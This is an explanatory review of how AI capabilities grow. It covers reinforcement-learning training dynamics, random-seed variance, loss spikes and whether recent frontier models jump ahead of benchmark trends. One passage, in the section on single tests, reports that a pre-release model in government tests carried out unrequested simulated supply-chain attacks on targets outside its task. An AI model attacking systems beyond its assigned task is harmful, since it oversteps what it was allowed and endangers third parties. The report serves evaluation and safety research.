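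The model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. On MATH, another set of mathematics problems, the model quickly reached 90% to 95% accuracy on the easier questions, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

This was a large gain, but the model could already solve some problems at the start. At a pass rate of 15.6%, a model has about a 93% chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. The clearest jump in the run also had an external cause. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and answer length rose sharply. Someone who saw only the curve might have mistaken this for a spontaneous breakthrough.

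DeepSeek also drew attention to an intermediate version of the model that, while solving an equation, wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back over its work. The team presented this as a sign that the model had learned to reconsider its approach without being taught to. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. These increases happened close to the change in the length limit, so longer answers may account for some of them. Overall use of ten reflective words, including "mistake" and "verify", rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level.

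Liu and colleagues checked whether the behaviour was new by giving 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model the run started from. Some of its answers already contained phrases such as "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". DeepSeek-R1-Zero used such phrases more often, but answers with them were not necessarily more accurate. Reinforcement learning therefore made an existing behaviour more frequent, and that behaviour alone doesn't explain the higher scores.

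Liu and colleagues also questioned whether longer answers are a sign of better reasoning. GRPO favours long wrong answers because it divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token of a wrong answer with 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would in one with 1,000. When they removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and the model performed as well with fewer tokens.

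### Getting off zero with partial credit and easier problems

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) studies what happens when the starting model appears unable to solve any of the problems. Its puzzles are based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape. The team invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it. In the main experiment, the model had to write a program that accepted any tape containing a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, failed every puzzle even with 128 attempts.

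Ordinary GRPO made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, still writing almost no fully correct programs. The team then switched back to all-or-nothing rewards, starting from the partly trained model. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. The success rate then rose sharply, and the trained model solved the whole family of puzzles.

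The model was probably still learning during the plateau, but slowly. Each training step used 48 puzzles, with 16 attempts at each. At a pass rate of 0.5%, three or four puzzles per step would include a success, enough to move the parameters a little. Sun and colleagues call the late rise grokking, but it occurred in the training reward, so it is closer to abrupt learning.

They also found ways to make the jump happen earlier. Saving successful attempts and reusing them did this, although the model then improved more slowly than in the ordinary run. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue its answer also worked, but made training less stable.

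Practising on easier puzzles could replace partial credit if the puzzles were the right kind. After some basic training, one copy of the model practised recognising colour patterns, while another practised treating the colours as digits of a binary number. The two sets of puzzles were similarly difficult, but only the first prepared the model for the target puzzles, which also involve recognising patterns. On a harder family of puzzles, the model never wrote a fully correct program, even with partial credit.

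A mixture of difficulties can work without anyone arranging the problems in order. Suppose that a problem has L steps, and the model must get all of them right with the same chance of success at each. Practice on short problems then helps with long ones:

| Steps in the problem | Pass rate at 80% per step | Groups of 16 with a success | Pass rate at 95% per step | Groups of 16 with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
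| 5 | 33% | 99.8% | 77% | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 17% | 36% | 99.9% |
| 40 | 0.013% | 0.2% | 13% | 89% |

At 80% accuracy per step, the model learns almost nothing from the 40-step problems. Training on the shorter problems can raise its accuracy to 95% per step, and then the 40-step problems become useful as well.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a small transformer that can already perform each step and has to learn to combine them. If problem lengths increase gradually, the model progresses steadily from easier problems to harder ones. If there is a large gap in lengths, it masters the short problems, stalls, and may later improve suddenly. In a simplified calculation, a model with 99% accuracy per step gets all 16 attempts right on 45% of five-step problems, so it learns nothing more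 from those problems, but its pass rate on 1,000-step problems is only 0.004%.

Huang and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. Models improved steadily when trained on a full range of lengths, but widely spaced lengths led to long plateaus, only some of which ended in a jump. The choice of training problems can therefore determine whether the same model learns smoothly, abruptly or not at all. Their proof also explains why partial credit and worked examples help. When only the final answer is rewarded, the gradient becomes exponentially small beyond a certain problem length, but supervised training on the intermediate steps can get past that length.

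### New abilities or more reliable ones?

When a model's success rate rises from near zero, the model may only have become more likely to produce solutions it could already find, rather than gained a new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by allowing models many attempts at each problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

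Models did better after reinforcement learning than before it when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During another training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

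An example with two problems shows how both can happen. Suppose the base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve the first and would have a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model could solve only the first.

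Lucky guesses might inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. In a set of school-level problems, the base model answered 25 of the hard ones correctly, and for 24 of those it had at least one properly reasoned solution. They also found that the base model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, which means training a model on solutions written by a stronger model, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

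Sun and colleagues' puzzles are the clearest evidence on the other side, because the model went from no successes in 128 attempts per puzzle to solving them all. But seeing no successes does not prove that the model could never have succeeded. If its pass rate were one in 10,000, it would still have about a 28% chance of failing all 12,800 attempts on 100 test puzzles. At that rate, with 768 attempts in each training step, it would succeed about once every 13 steps. Partial credit may have raised the chance of a solution that was already possible but extremely rare.

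Their second experiment tested whether the learning carried over to new problems. The model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and its score jumped to about 70% near step 200. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features it had practised only separately, up from nearly zero. It still failed almost completely when the ball followed unusual, perfectly repeating paths, which required a different kind of solution.

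The length of training may also affect the result. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that success with many attempts fell sharply for the first 160 steps, then rose slowly along with success on a single attempt. A comparison at step 160 would support Yue and colleagues more strongly than one made later. They left open whether much longer training could take a model past its base. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a prolonged-training project that reported gains on puzzles its base model did poorly on. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that training on a planned sequence of tasks can also take a model past its base.

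The disagreement depends partly on how rare a solution has to be before it counts as absent. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Most of the evidence from ordinary mathematics and coding suggests that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve, rather than giving them new abilities. But for someone who gets one answer from a chatbot, a rise from one success in 10,000 to near certainty is in practice a new ability.

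### Why the average can rise smoothly

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found much more orderly progress than the puzzle experiments suggest. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the pass rate changes with training compute, and fitted this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. In their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the next 50,000. Three repeats of their method had ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

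The formula allows fast improvement. If B is 2, a run goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain as compute increases fourfold. Khatri and colleagues left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because including them made the fits less stable. A stall at the very beginning would therefore have little effect on their curves.

More importantly, they measured the average pass rate on 1,000 problems. In the simple growth equation, problems that start at pass rates of 10%, 3%, 1%, 0.3% and 0.1% reach 50% after about 13, 39, 108, 344 and 1,013 units of time. Each takes roughly three times as long as the one before, so the average makes about a fifth of its total gain each time training time triples. The average rises steadily when training time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, even though each hard problem stalls and then jumps, much as the many small drops in Michaud and colleagues' model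 add up to a smooth loss curve.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked pass rates on individual problems while training a small model on school mathematics. Under GRPO, pass rates moved towards either zero or 100%, which the average does not show. The paper's proposed method kept more problems at intermediate pass rates, where the model could still learn from them. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that the overall reward also improves in sudden jumps between plateaus. That prediction is hard to reconcile with Khatri and colleagues' curves unless the jumps are small or occur early.

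Forecasts of these curves are still short-range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared Khatri and colleagues' formula with a simpler one, in which the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both formulas fitted past results well and reliably predicted mathematics scores at up to twice the compute, but their predictions for coding and planning varied more. OpenAI's pretraining forecast for GPT-4, by comparison, covered a thousandfold increase in compute.

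An accurate forecast of the average also doesn't show which problems the model will solve next. Sun and colleagues recommend tracking the hardest problems separately, because mixing them with many easier ones hides the model's progress on them and gives it fewer chances to practise them.

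## How far can chance decide which training run succeeds?

Two teams could use the same network design, data and settings and still end up with different models if their random seeds differ. Measuring the seed's effect takes many repeated training runs, which are expensive for large models. EleutherAI estimated in *Pythia* (2023) that training with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million.

### Hundreds of runs that differ only in the seed

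Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, avoided most of the expense of repeated training by using small models. At each of several sizes, they trained 200 transformers, differing only in their random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly, with relatively few models in between.

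Larger networks were more likely to fall in the successful cluster. The most common score jumped at one size, but the share of networks scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually, as did the average score of those networks.

Highly successful runs first appeared when the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and the split into two clusters appeared abruptly at that size. Most runs still failed until the networks were larger, so a researcher who trained only one network of each size would probably overestimate how large a network the task requires.

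Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token in each answer, which changes continuously as a model improves. The models still formed two clusters, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

They found similar clusters in Qwen2.5, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions, using 80 random seeds. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored close to zero. At 10%, some scored close to zero and others scored 25%, the score expected from guessing, or more. Above 20%, every model scored at least about 25%. A score near zero means the model failed to pick any option, so luck mainly decided whether a model relearned the test's format. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format consistently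 from the 10% mixture. Most of each network kept its original training, so this is only indirect evidence about runs that start from scratch.

A third experiment trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "The baker who can't swim will dance" becomes "Will the baker who can't swim dance?" A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb would instead produce "Can't the baker who swim will dance?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules. Models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, which suggests that they applied neither consistently. Models with six layers all learned a consistent rule. Most scored 100%, but some seeds produced models that learned the wrong rule and scored zero.

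A larger network can be less likely to succeed. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to count from one number to another, the average score on sequences longer than those in training fell as they widened the networks, then rose as they widened them further. The average fell because fewer models succeeded, although the successful ones kept improving as the networks widened.

### Reading a curve drawn from single runs

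If p is the chance that a run succeeds, S the average score of successful runs and F the average score of failed ones, then

average score = p × S + (1 − p) × F

In a graph with one run per size, each point is close to S or F, the scores for success and failure, and never shows the average. Suppose that success scores 100, failure scores 0, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score would rise steadily from 10 to 90. But about 70% of single-run graphs would show a perfect jump, with one or more zeros followed only by scores of 100. The jump would come at the second size in 15% of all graphs, the third in 34% and the fourth in 23%. In about a quarter of graphs, the score would fall at least once from one size to the next.

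Using the same random seed at every size does not remove the effect of chance, because networks of different sizes still start with unrelated parameters. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that scores jumped between sizes with one seed and rose almost in a straight line with another.

These results suggest that a jump in ability between two model sizes might have appeared between different sizes in another pair of runs. This could be so even when the smaller model lacks the ability and the larger one has it, as Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence requires. Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia results fit this, since the random seed determined whether some small models learned to copy a repeated string.

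But the probability of success can change abruptly. In the grammar experiment, average accuracy across seeds jumped from near zero to about 80% once a tenth of one part of the training data had the sentence structure that favours the right rule. A forecaster would have to predict both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run, and single runs provide little information about that chance.

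### Bad luck in the logs of large runs

Loss spikes, which are sudden rises in the training loss, are a more visible kind of bad luck found in published logs of large runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six language models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account. While training the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, the team usually responded to a spike by resuming from the latest checkpoint. Forty times, mostly after spikes, it went further back, by up to 4,217 steps.

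Near step 199,500, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from a checkpoint just before the jump, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but more spikes followed. About a thousand steps later, the run restarted more than 40 times from one checkpoint before rolling back further allowed it to continue.

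In the first phase of this model's training, 69% of spikes occurred in stretches that the team later discarded, so the finished model's history omits most of them.

The team also trained models with 3.7 billion and 7 billion parameters on the same 22 trillion tokens, in different orders. The smaller one needed one rollback and the larger one needed 43. The team trained each model only once, so we can't tell how much of that difference came from size, data order or the other random choices.

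*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures made Meta's researchers restart training of their 175-billion-parameter model by hand at least 35 times in two months. When the loss got out of control, they lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint. According to *COPUS* (2026), the loss spiked about 20 times while Google was training PaLM. Each time, the developers went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch of data that seemed responsible.

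Chance affects loss spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) compares two runs of a 162-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seed, and only one spiked. Skipping the suspect batches only delayed further spikes, which suggests the underlying problem was in the network's state.

But developers can make spikes less likely. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports no spikes in an entire pretraining run and credits how its developers scaled the starting parameters and the signals between layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that rollbacks did not stop spikes from returning in DeepSeek's latest models. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers and found two techniques that kept training stable, though it did not fully understand why they worked.

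Many loss spikes do no lasting harm. In *BioMatrix* (2026), the loss recovered without intervention, and checkpoints from before and after each spike performed about equally well on held-out data. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) distinguishes these short spikes from long ones, which can lower test scores to the level of guessing.

A model's scores can also drop with no sign of trouble in the loss. One checkpoint of the 3.7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* scored about 28 percentage points lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, than the model had before. By the next checkpoint tested, the score had fully recovered. A team that stopped training at the low-scoring checkpoint and did not test an earlier one could wrongly conclude that the run had failed.

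### Ten teams and one winner

Suppose ten teams independently attempt something difficult, and each has a 10% chance of success. The chance that all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The chance that exactly one succeeds is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 39%. That leaves 26% for two or more successes. If at least one team succeeds, there is a 59% chance that it is the only one, even though all ten are equally good.

A team that can afford ten independent tries has a 65% chance of at least one success. Outsiders who hear only about the successful run might credit the team with an insight, when it mainly had the money to keep trying.

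A lone success is weak evidence of skill, even if some teams are more skilled than others. Suppose one of the ten teams is better and has a 30% chance of success, while the others have 10% each. When exactly one team succeeds, it is the better team only 30% of the time. That is more than the 10% for a team picked at random, but the winner is still probably one of the ordinary teams. Repeated success is much stronger evidence. If the same team is the only winner in two independent rounds, the chance that it is the better one rises to 62%, and after three rounds it is 86%.

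### How real developers differ from the ten teams

Teams borrow from one another, so their attempts are not independent. Zhang and colleagues largely copied GPT-3's settings, partly to reduce the risk of instability. The K2 Team took the layer counts and widths of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and based its two largest on a published DeepSeek design. DeepSeek published its two remedies for spikes so that others could study them.

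Shared methods mean that teams tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method everyone uses can work at all, and that each team then has a 20% chance of success with it. Each team's overall chance is still 10%, but a lone winner becomes much rarer:

| Assumption | No team succeeds | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 10% each | 35% | 39% | 26% |
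| Shared method, 10% each overall | 55% | 13% | 31% |
| Independent, 50% each | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

A rich team's ten tries probably share code, data and mistakes, so the same problem affects them. Under the shared-method assumption, the team's chance of at least one success falls from 65% to 45%.

The last row of the table matters because large developers work to raise their chances before an expensive run begins. Zhang and colleagues left out collections of text that seemed to make a 1.3-billion-parameter model unstable. The K2 Team used small models to choose its learning rates and data mixture. If precautions like these gave every team a 50% chance, luck alone would produce a lone winner only 1% of the time, and a real difference between the teams would better explain that result. But small tests can mislead. The K2 Team forecast that the mixture that worked best in its 1.5-billion-parameter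 runs would be the worst of three for a 32-billion-parameter model.

Restarting from a checkpoint also helps, but it is not a completely new try. The repeated spikes near step 199,538 show that a problem can persist when a run resumes from a nearby checkpoint. In Barak and colleagues' parity experiments, the time to success depended mainly on the starting parameters, which restarting halfway through a run does not change. *Interactive Training* (2025) adds that different experts might intervene differently in the same run and get different results, so the outcome of a restart depends on judgement as well as luck.

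A developer also has to notice that something is wrong. The K2 Team's automatic monitor tracked only the training loss. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5, the training loss varied smoothly across seeds even though the MMLU results formed clusters, so such a monitor could miss a model that had failed to learn the test. Stopping unlucky runs early is also hard. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used statistics of the runs' parameters to predict which runs would turn out badly, but they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to do so reliably.

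The ten-team calculation is most doubtful in treating success at one skill as a stand-in for the success of a whole model. If a model has an independent 50% chance of learning each of 1,000 skills, it will usually learn between about 470 and 530 of them. Two runs would then have almost the same average score, although which skills each one learned would still depend on luck.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared 50 Pythia training runs and found that average accuracy at each model size was similar across random seeds. The only two clear exceptions were runs that had loss spikes. But on individual questions, agreement between models with different seeds was only about halfway between the level expected by chance and a perfect match.

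Luck with random seeds could plausibly explain why one team is first with a single new ability. It is a much less plausible explanation for a lead on dozens of unrelated tests, because good and bad luck would tend to average out across them. Luck would average out less if many skills depended on a few others, because one unlucky failure could then hold back many skills at once. Settling this would take dozens of repeats of a leading model's pretraining, which nobody has published.

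Fine-tuning is cheaper to repeat, but its results can still vary a good deal between runs in larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and differed only in their random seed. Two scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7. Three runs are too few to measure the variation precisely, but this gap was larger than the effect of any change in data or method that the researchers tested. A team that made one of those changes and trained only once could easily mistake a lucky seed for an improvement.

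## Do released AI systems jump ahead of the trend, and how long do leads last?

Customers, rivals and forecasters usually see only the models an AI company releases, not its training runs. They call it a jump when a new model does much better than they expected. Checking that claim requires a record of how earlier models performed and a rule for projecting the trend from it.

### Measuring a jump in years

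AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of the history of technology that the research group last updated in 2020, offers one such rule. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far beyond what the past trend would predict, and measures its size in years:

size of jump = (new record − last record) / (earlier progress per year) − years since last record

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention now raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

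AI Impacts applied this rule to 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Ten events each gave at least one trend more than a century's worth of progress at once and clearly broke with the earlier pattern. Across all 38 trends, such events supplied an average of about 14% of the total progress. But 26 trends had no such event, and in the other 12 the average was 38%.

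Two of the trends involved AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, which a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. The ImageNet result is weak evidence, because the group had only two earlier years of results to draw a trend from.

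A ten-year threshold is also very hard to meet in a fast-moving field. A technology that doubles every year would have to improve about a thousandfold at once to meet it, while one that doubles every century would need to improve by only 7%.

The study probably overstates how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain them. In these trends, 1.4% of new data points were clear jumps of a century or more of progress. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar technologies.

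The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher extends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a steady or exponential trend in ship size. However, warships had been growing along an ever-steeper curve, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

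Whether a technology jumps ahead of the trend also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were a more cost-effective explosive.

### How steady progress made crossing the Atlantic suddenly faster

Passenger ships had been gradually getting faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. They crossed in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Their aeroplane was 351 years ahead of the trend for carrying military loads across the ocean.

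The sudden change was in aeroplanes' ability to cross the ocean, not in their speed. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in airspeed records until 1956.

The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes gained both range and speed over the next 16 years, but the gains in speed didn't affect the transatlantic speed record until an aeroplane could fly far enough to cross. The record then reflected all 16 years of improvement in speed at once.

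Such a jump can be predictable. Grace points out that a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes, and anyone who followed both trends could have forecast that the first missile with enough range would break the speed record by a wide margin.

AI agents could produce jumps in the same way. Suppose a model writes better code every month but always loses track of a project after a day. A company that needs week-long projects finished would get nothing from the better code until the model could keep track of one for a week, and would then benefit from all the improvement at once.

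Other jumps mark the start of a faster trend. In 1987, researchers found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any before it. The jump equaled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The material belonged to a new family, and the record temperature began rising 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41.

### Recent models against the trend

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score to date has risen almost linearly since September 2024, at about 14 points a year.

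Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives its score as 166. The trend predicts a gain of about 3.3 points over those 86 days, and the actual gain was about 3.5. By AI Impacts' formula, Astra was less than a week ahead of the trend. A score of 167 would have put it about a month ahead.

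Even a difference of a month would be too small to mean much, because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks. Fable 5 scores 161.0 in one edition of the index and 162.5 in another, a gap equal to more than five weeks of progress.

None of the 13 models that set records from September 2024 to June 2026 was more than about six weeks ahead of Epoch's trend line, partly because Epoch fitted the line to those same models. Astra is a fairer test because it came out after the fit. The line predicted a score of 165.3 for its release date, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. A model would have to be nearly five months ahead of the line to score above that interval, so a moderate jump could still fall within it.

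The clearest departure from the trend came in 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch fitted a separate line to models without this training, whose record score rose by only about 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in mid-December 2024, when that line had reached 134.3. This put o1 about 16 months ahead of the line and above its 90% interval.

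Like the superconductor of 1987, o1 belonged to a new family that then improved faster than the old one. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI also found that progress sped up by about 90% in 2024, but it dated the change to April, five months before the first reasoning models came out. It is therefore less certain when and why progress sped up than whether it did.

By AI Impacts' standard, even o1 was a small jump. At the present rate, a single release would have to gain 140 points to count as a ten-year discontinuity, whereas the total rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra was about 40 points. A jump of a year or two could still matter a great deal to people who had planned for steady progress.

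Released models may also give an incomplete picture of the trend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed how fast research was speeding up inside Anthropic in October 2026. According to Globaia, METR's figure for the benchmark trend was higher than Anthropic's published figure, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

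### Why single tests jump further than broad indices

Scores on single tests have moved much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5%. In September, the foundation measured Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

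OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on the same test, using a second harness with features that OpenAI designed to help the model manage long stretches of text. Changing the harness added 37 points without any change in the model, and only the lower score is comparable with the earlier one.

Mathematics shows a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares models on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored below 10%, and Fable 5 scored 88% about half a year later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released between them, scored about 75%, so the leap looks large partly because comparing only the two Anthropic models leaves out those in between.

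In cybersecurity, OpenAI used a test called ExploitBench to measure whether its models could turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 78.5%, and Astra scored 100%. The UK AI Security Institute measured how often models completed simulated attacks on targets outside their task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the increase may reflect a greater tendency to attack as well as greater skill.

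A single test can leap while general ability improves steadily, because each test covers only a narrow range of difficulty. Imagine ten tests with difficulties from 1 to 10, and suppose that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−4 × (ability − difficulty)))

As a model's ability rises from 4.5 to 5.5, its score on the fifth test rises from 12% to 88%. The model has already nearly mastered the three easiest tests and still fails the four hardest, so its average over all ten rises only from 40% to 50%. If ability keeps improving at the same pace, its score on the sixth test will jump next. This effect is separate from that of all-or-nothing scoring.

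Test designers add to the effect by choosing problems that current models cannot solve. Scores on a new test therefore start near zero, and they will climb steeply if the problems are only slightly too hard for those models.

Companies also choose which results to feature, much as AI Impacts chose trends that looked promising. The introduction to OpenAI's announcement highlights three tests on which Astra scored 98% or more. Further down, the announcement reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra worked much faster on that test, but a reader who saw only those two scores would probably call the improvement modest.

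A developer can also improve one behaviour without raising general ability much. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models on a test of factual knowledge fell from 92% to 51% with Astra. This rate is how often a model that doesn't know the right answer gives a wrong one instead of saying so. Correct answers rose only modestly, so most of the gain came from Astra declining to answer.

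These differences between tasks partly cancel out in a broad index. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index but scored 164 on the software version, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167. Although Astra was the best model overall, a software company could reasonably have considered it slightly worse than Fable 5.1.

An on-trend score on a broad index therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous level of skill in one area. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, although the model's overall score was close to Epoch's trend line.

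### The dispute over Claude Mythos

Anthropic called its early 2026 model Claude Mythos a "step change" in ability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the industry's claims, replied that it was close to the existing trend.

Epoch AI lists an early preview of Mythos without a score, so its index cannot settle this directly, but the next generation offers indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. If that was also true of version 5, Fable 5's score is a fair guide to Mythos 5's general ability. Fable 5 was only about two weeks ahead of Epoch's line, which favours Marcus's view for that generation.

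Fable 5 was, however, a large step up from Anthropic's earlier models. Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, scored 157.7 on the index. Fable 5 scored almost 5 points more, which equals about four months of progress at the industry's usual pace. But it beat OpenAI's best model by less than one point, so a customer who used only Anthropic's models could have seen a jump when the industry's top score barely rose.

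Anthropic's staff might see it that way too. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool, calling Fable 5 "the biggest step up I've felt in our models since Opus 4.5". Cherny works for the company that sells the model, and he was describing how it felt to use. But by Epoch's scores, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was slightly larger, at 5.0 points.

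Whether people notice an improvement also depends on what they use a model for, and someone who asks only easy questions can't see the difference. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi judges that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

METR's time horizons once offered another test. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Recent estimates suggest that horizons double about every four months, so a model one or two months newer should have reached 14 to 17 hours.

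METR measured a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview, which fits both a model exactly on trend and one far above it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. A better estimate would need longer tasks, including many that the model fails. Until METR has enough of these tasks, its measurements cannot show whether the newest models have jumped ahead of the trend.

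### How long a model stays in front

GPT-4 held the top score on Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. Epoch calculates that the median lead after GPT-4's lasted about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads was o1's, at 98 days.

GPT-4's lead was large as well as long. Four months after its release, the best model from another company, Anthropic's Claude 2, scored 6.7 points lower, a gap worth about a year of progress at the rate of the time. In September 2026, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 was worth about seven weeks of progress. Epoch does not publish index scores for models released before 2023, so the index cannot show whether GPT-4 was itself a jump ahead of the trend.

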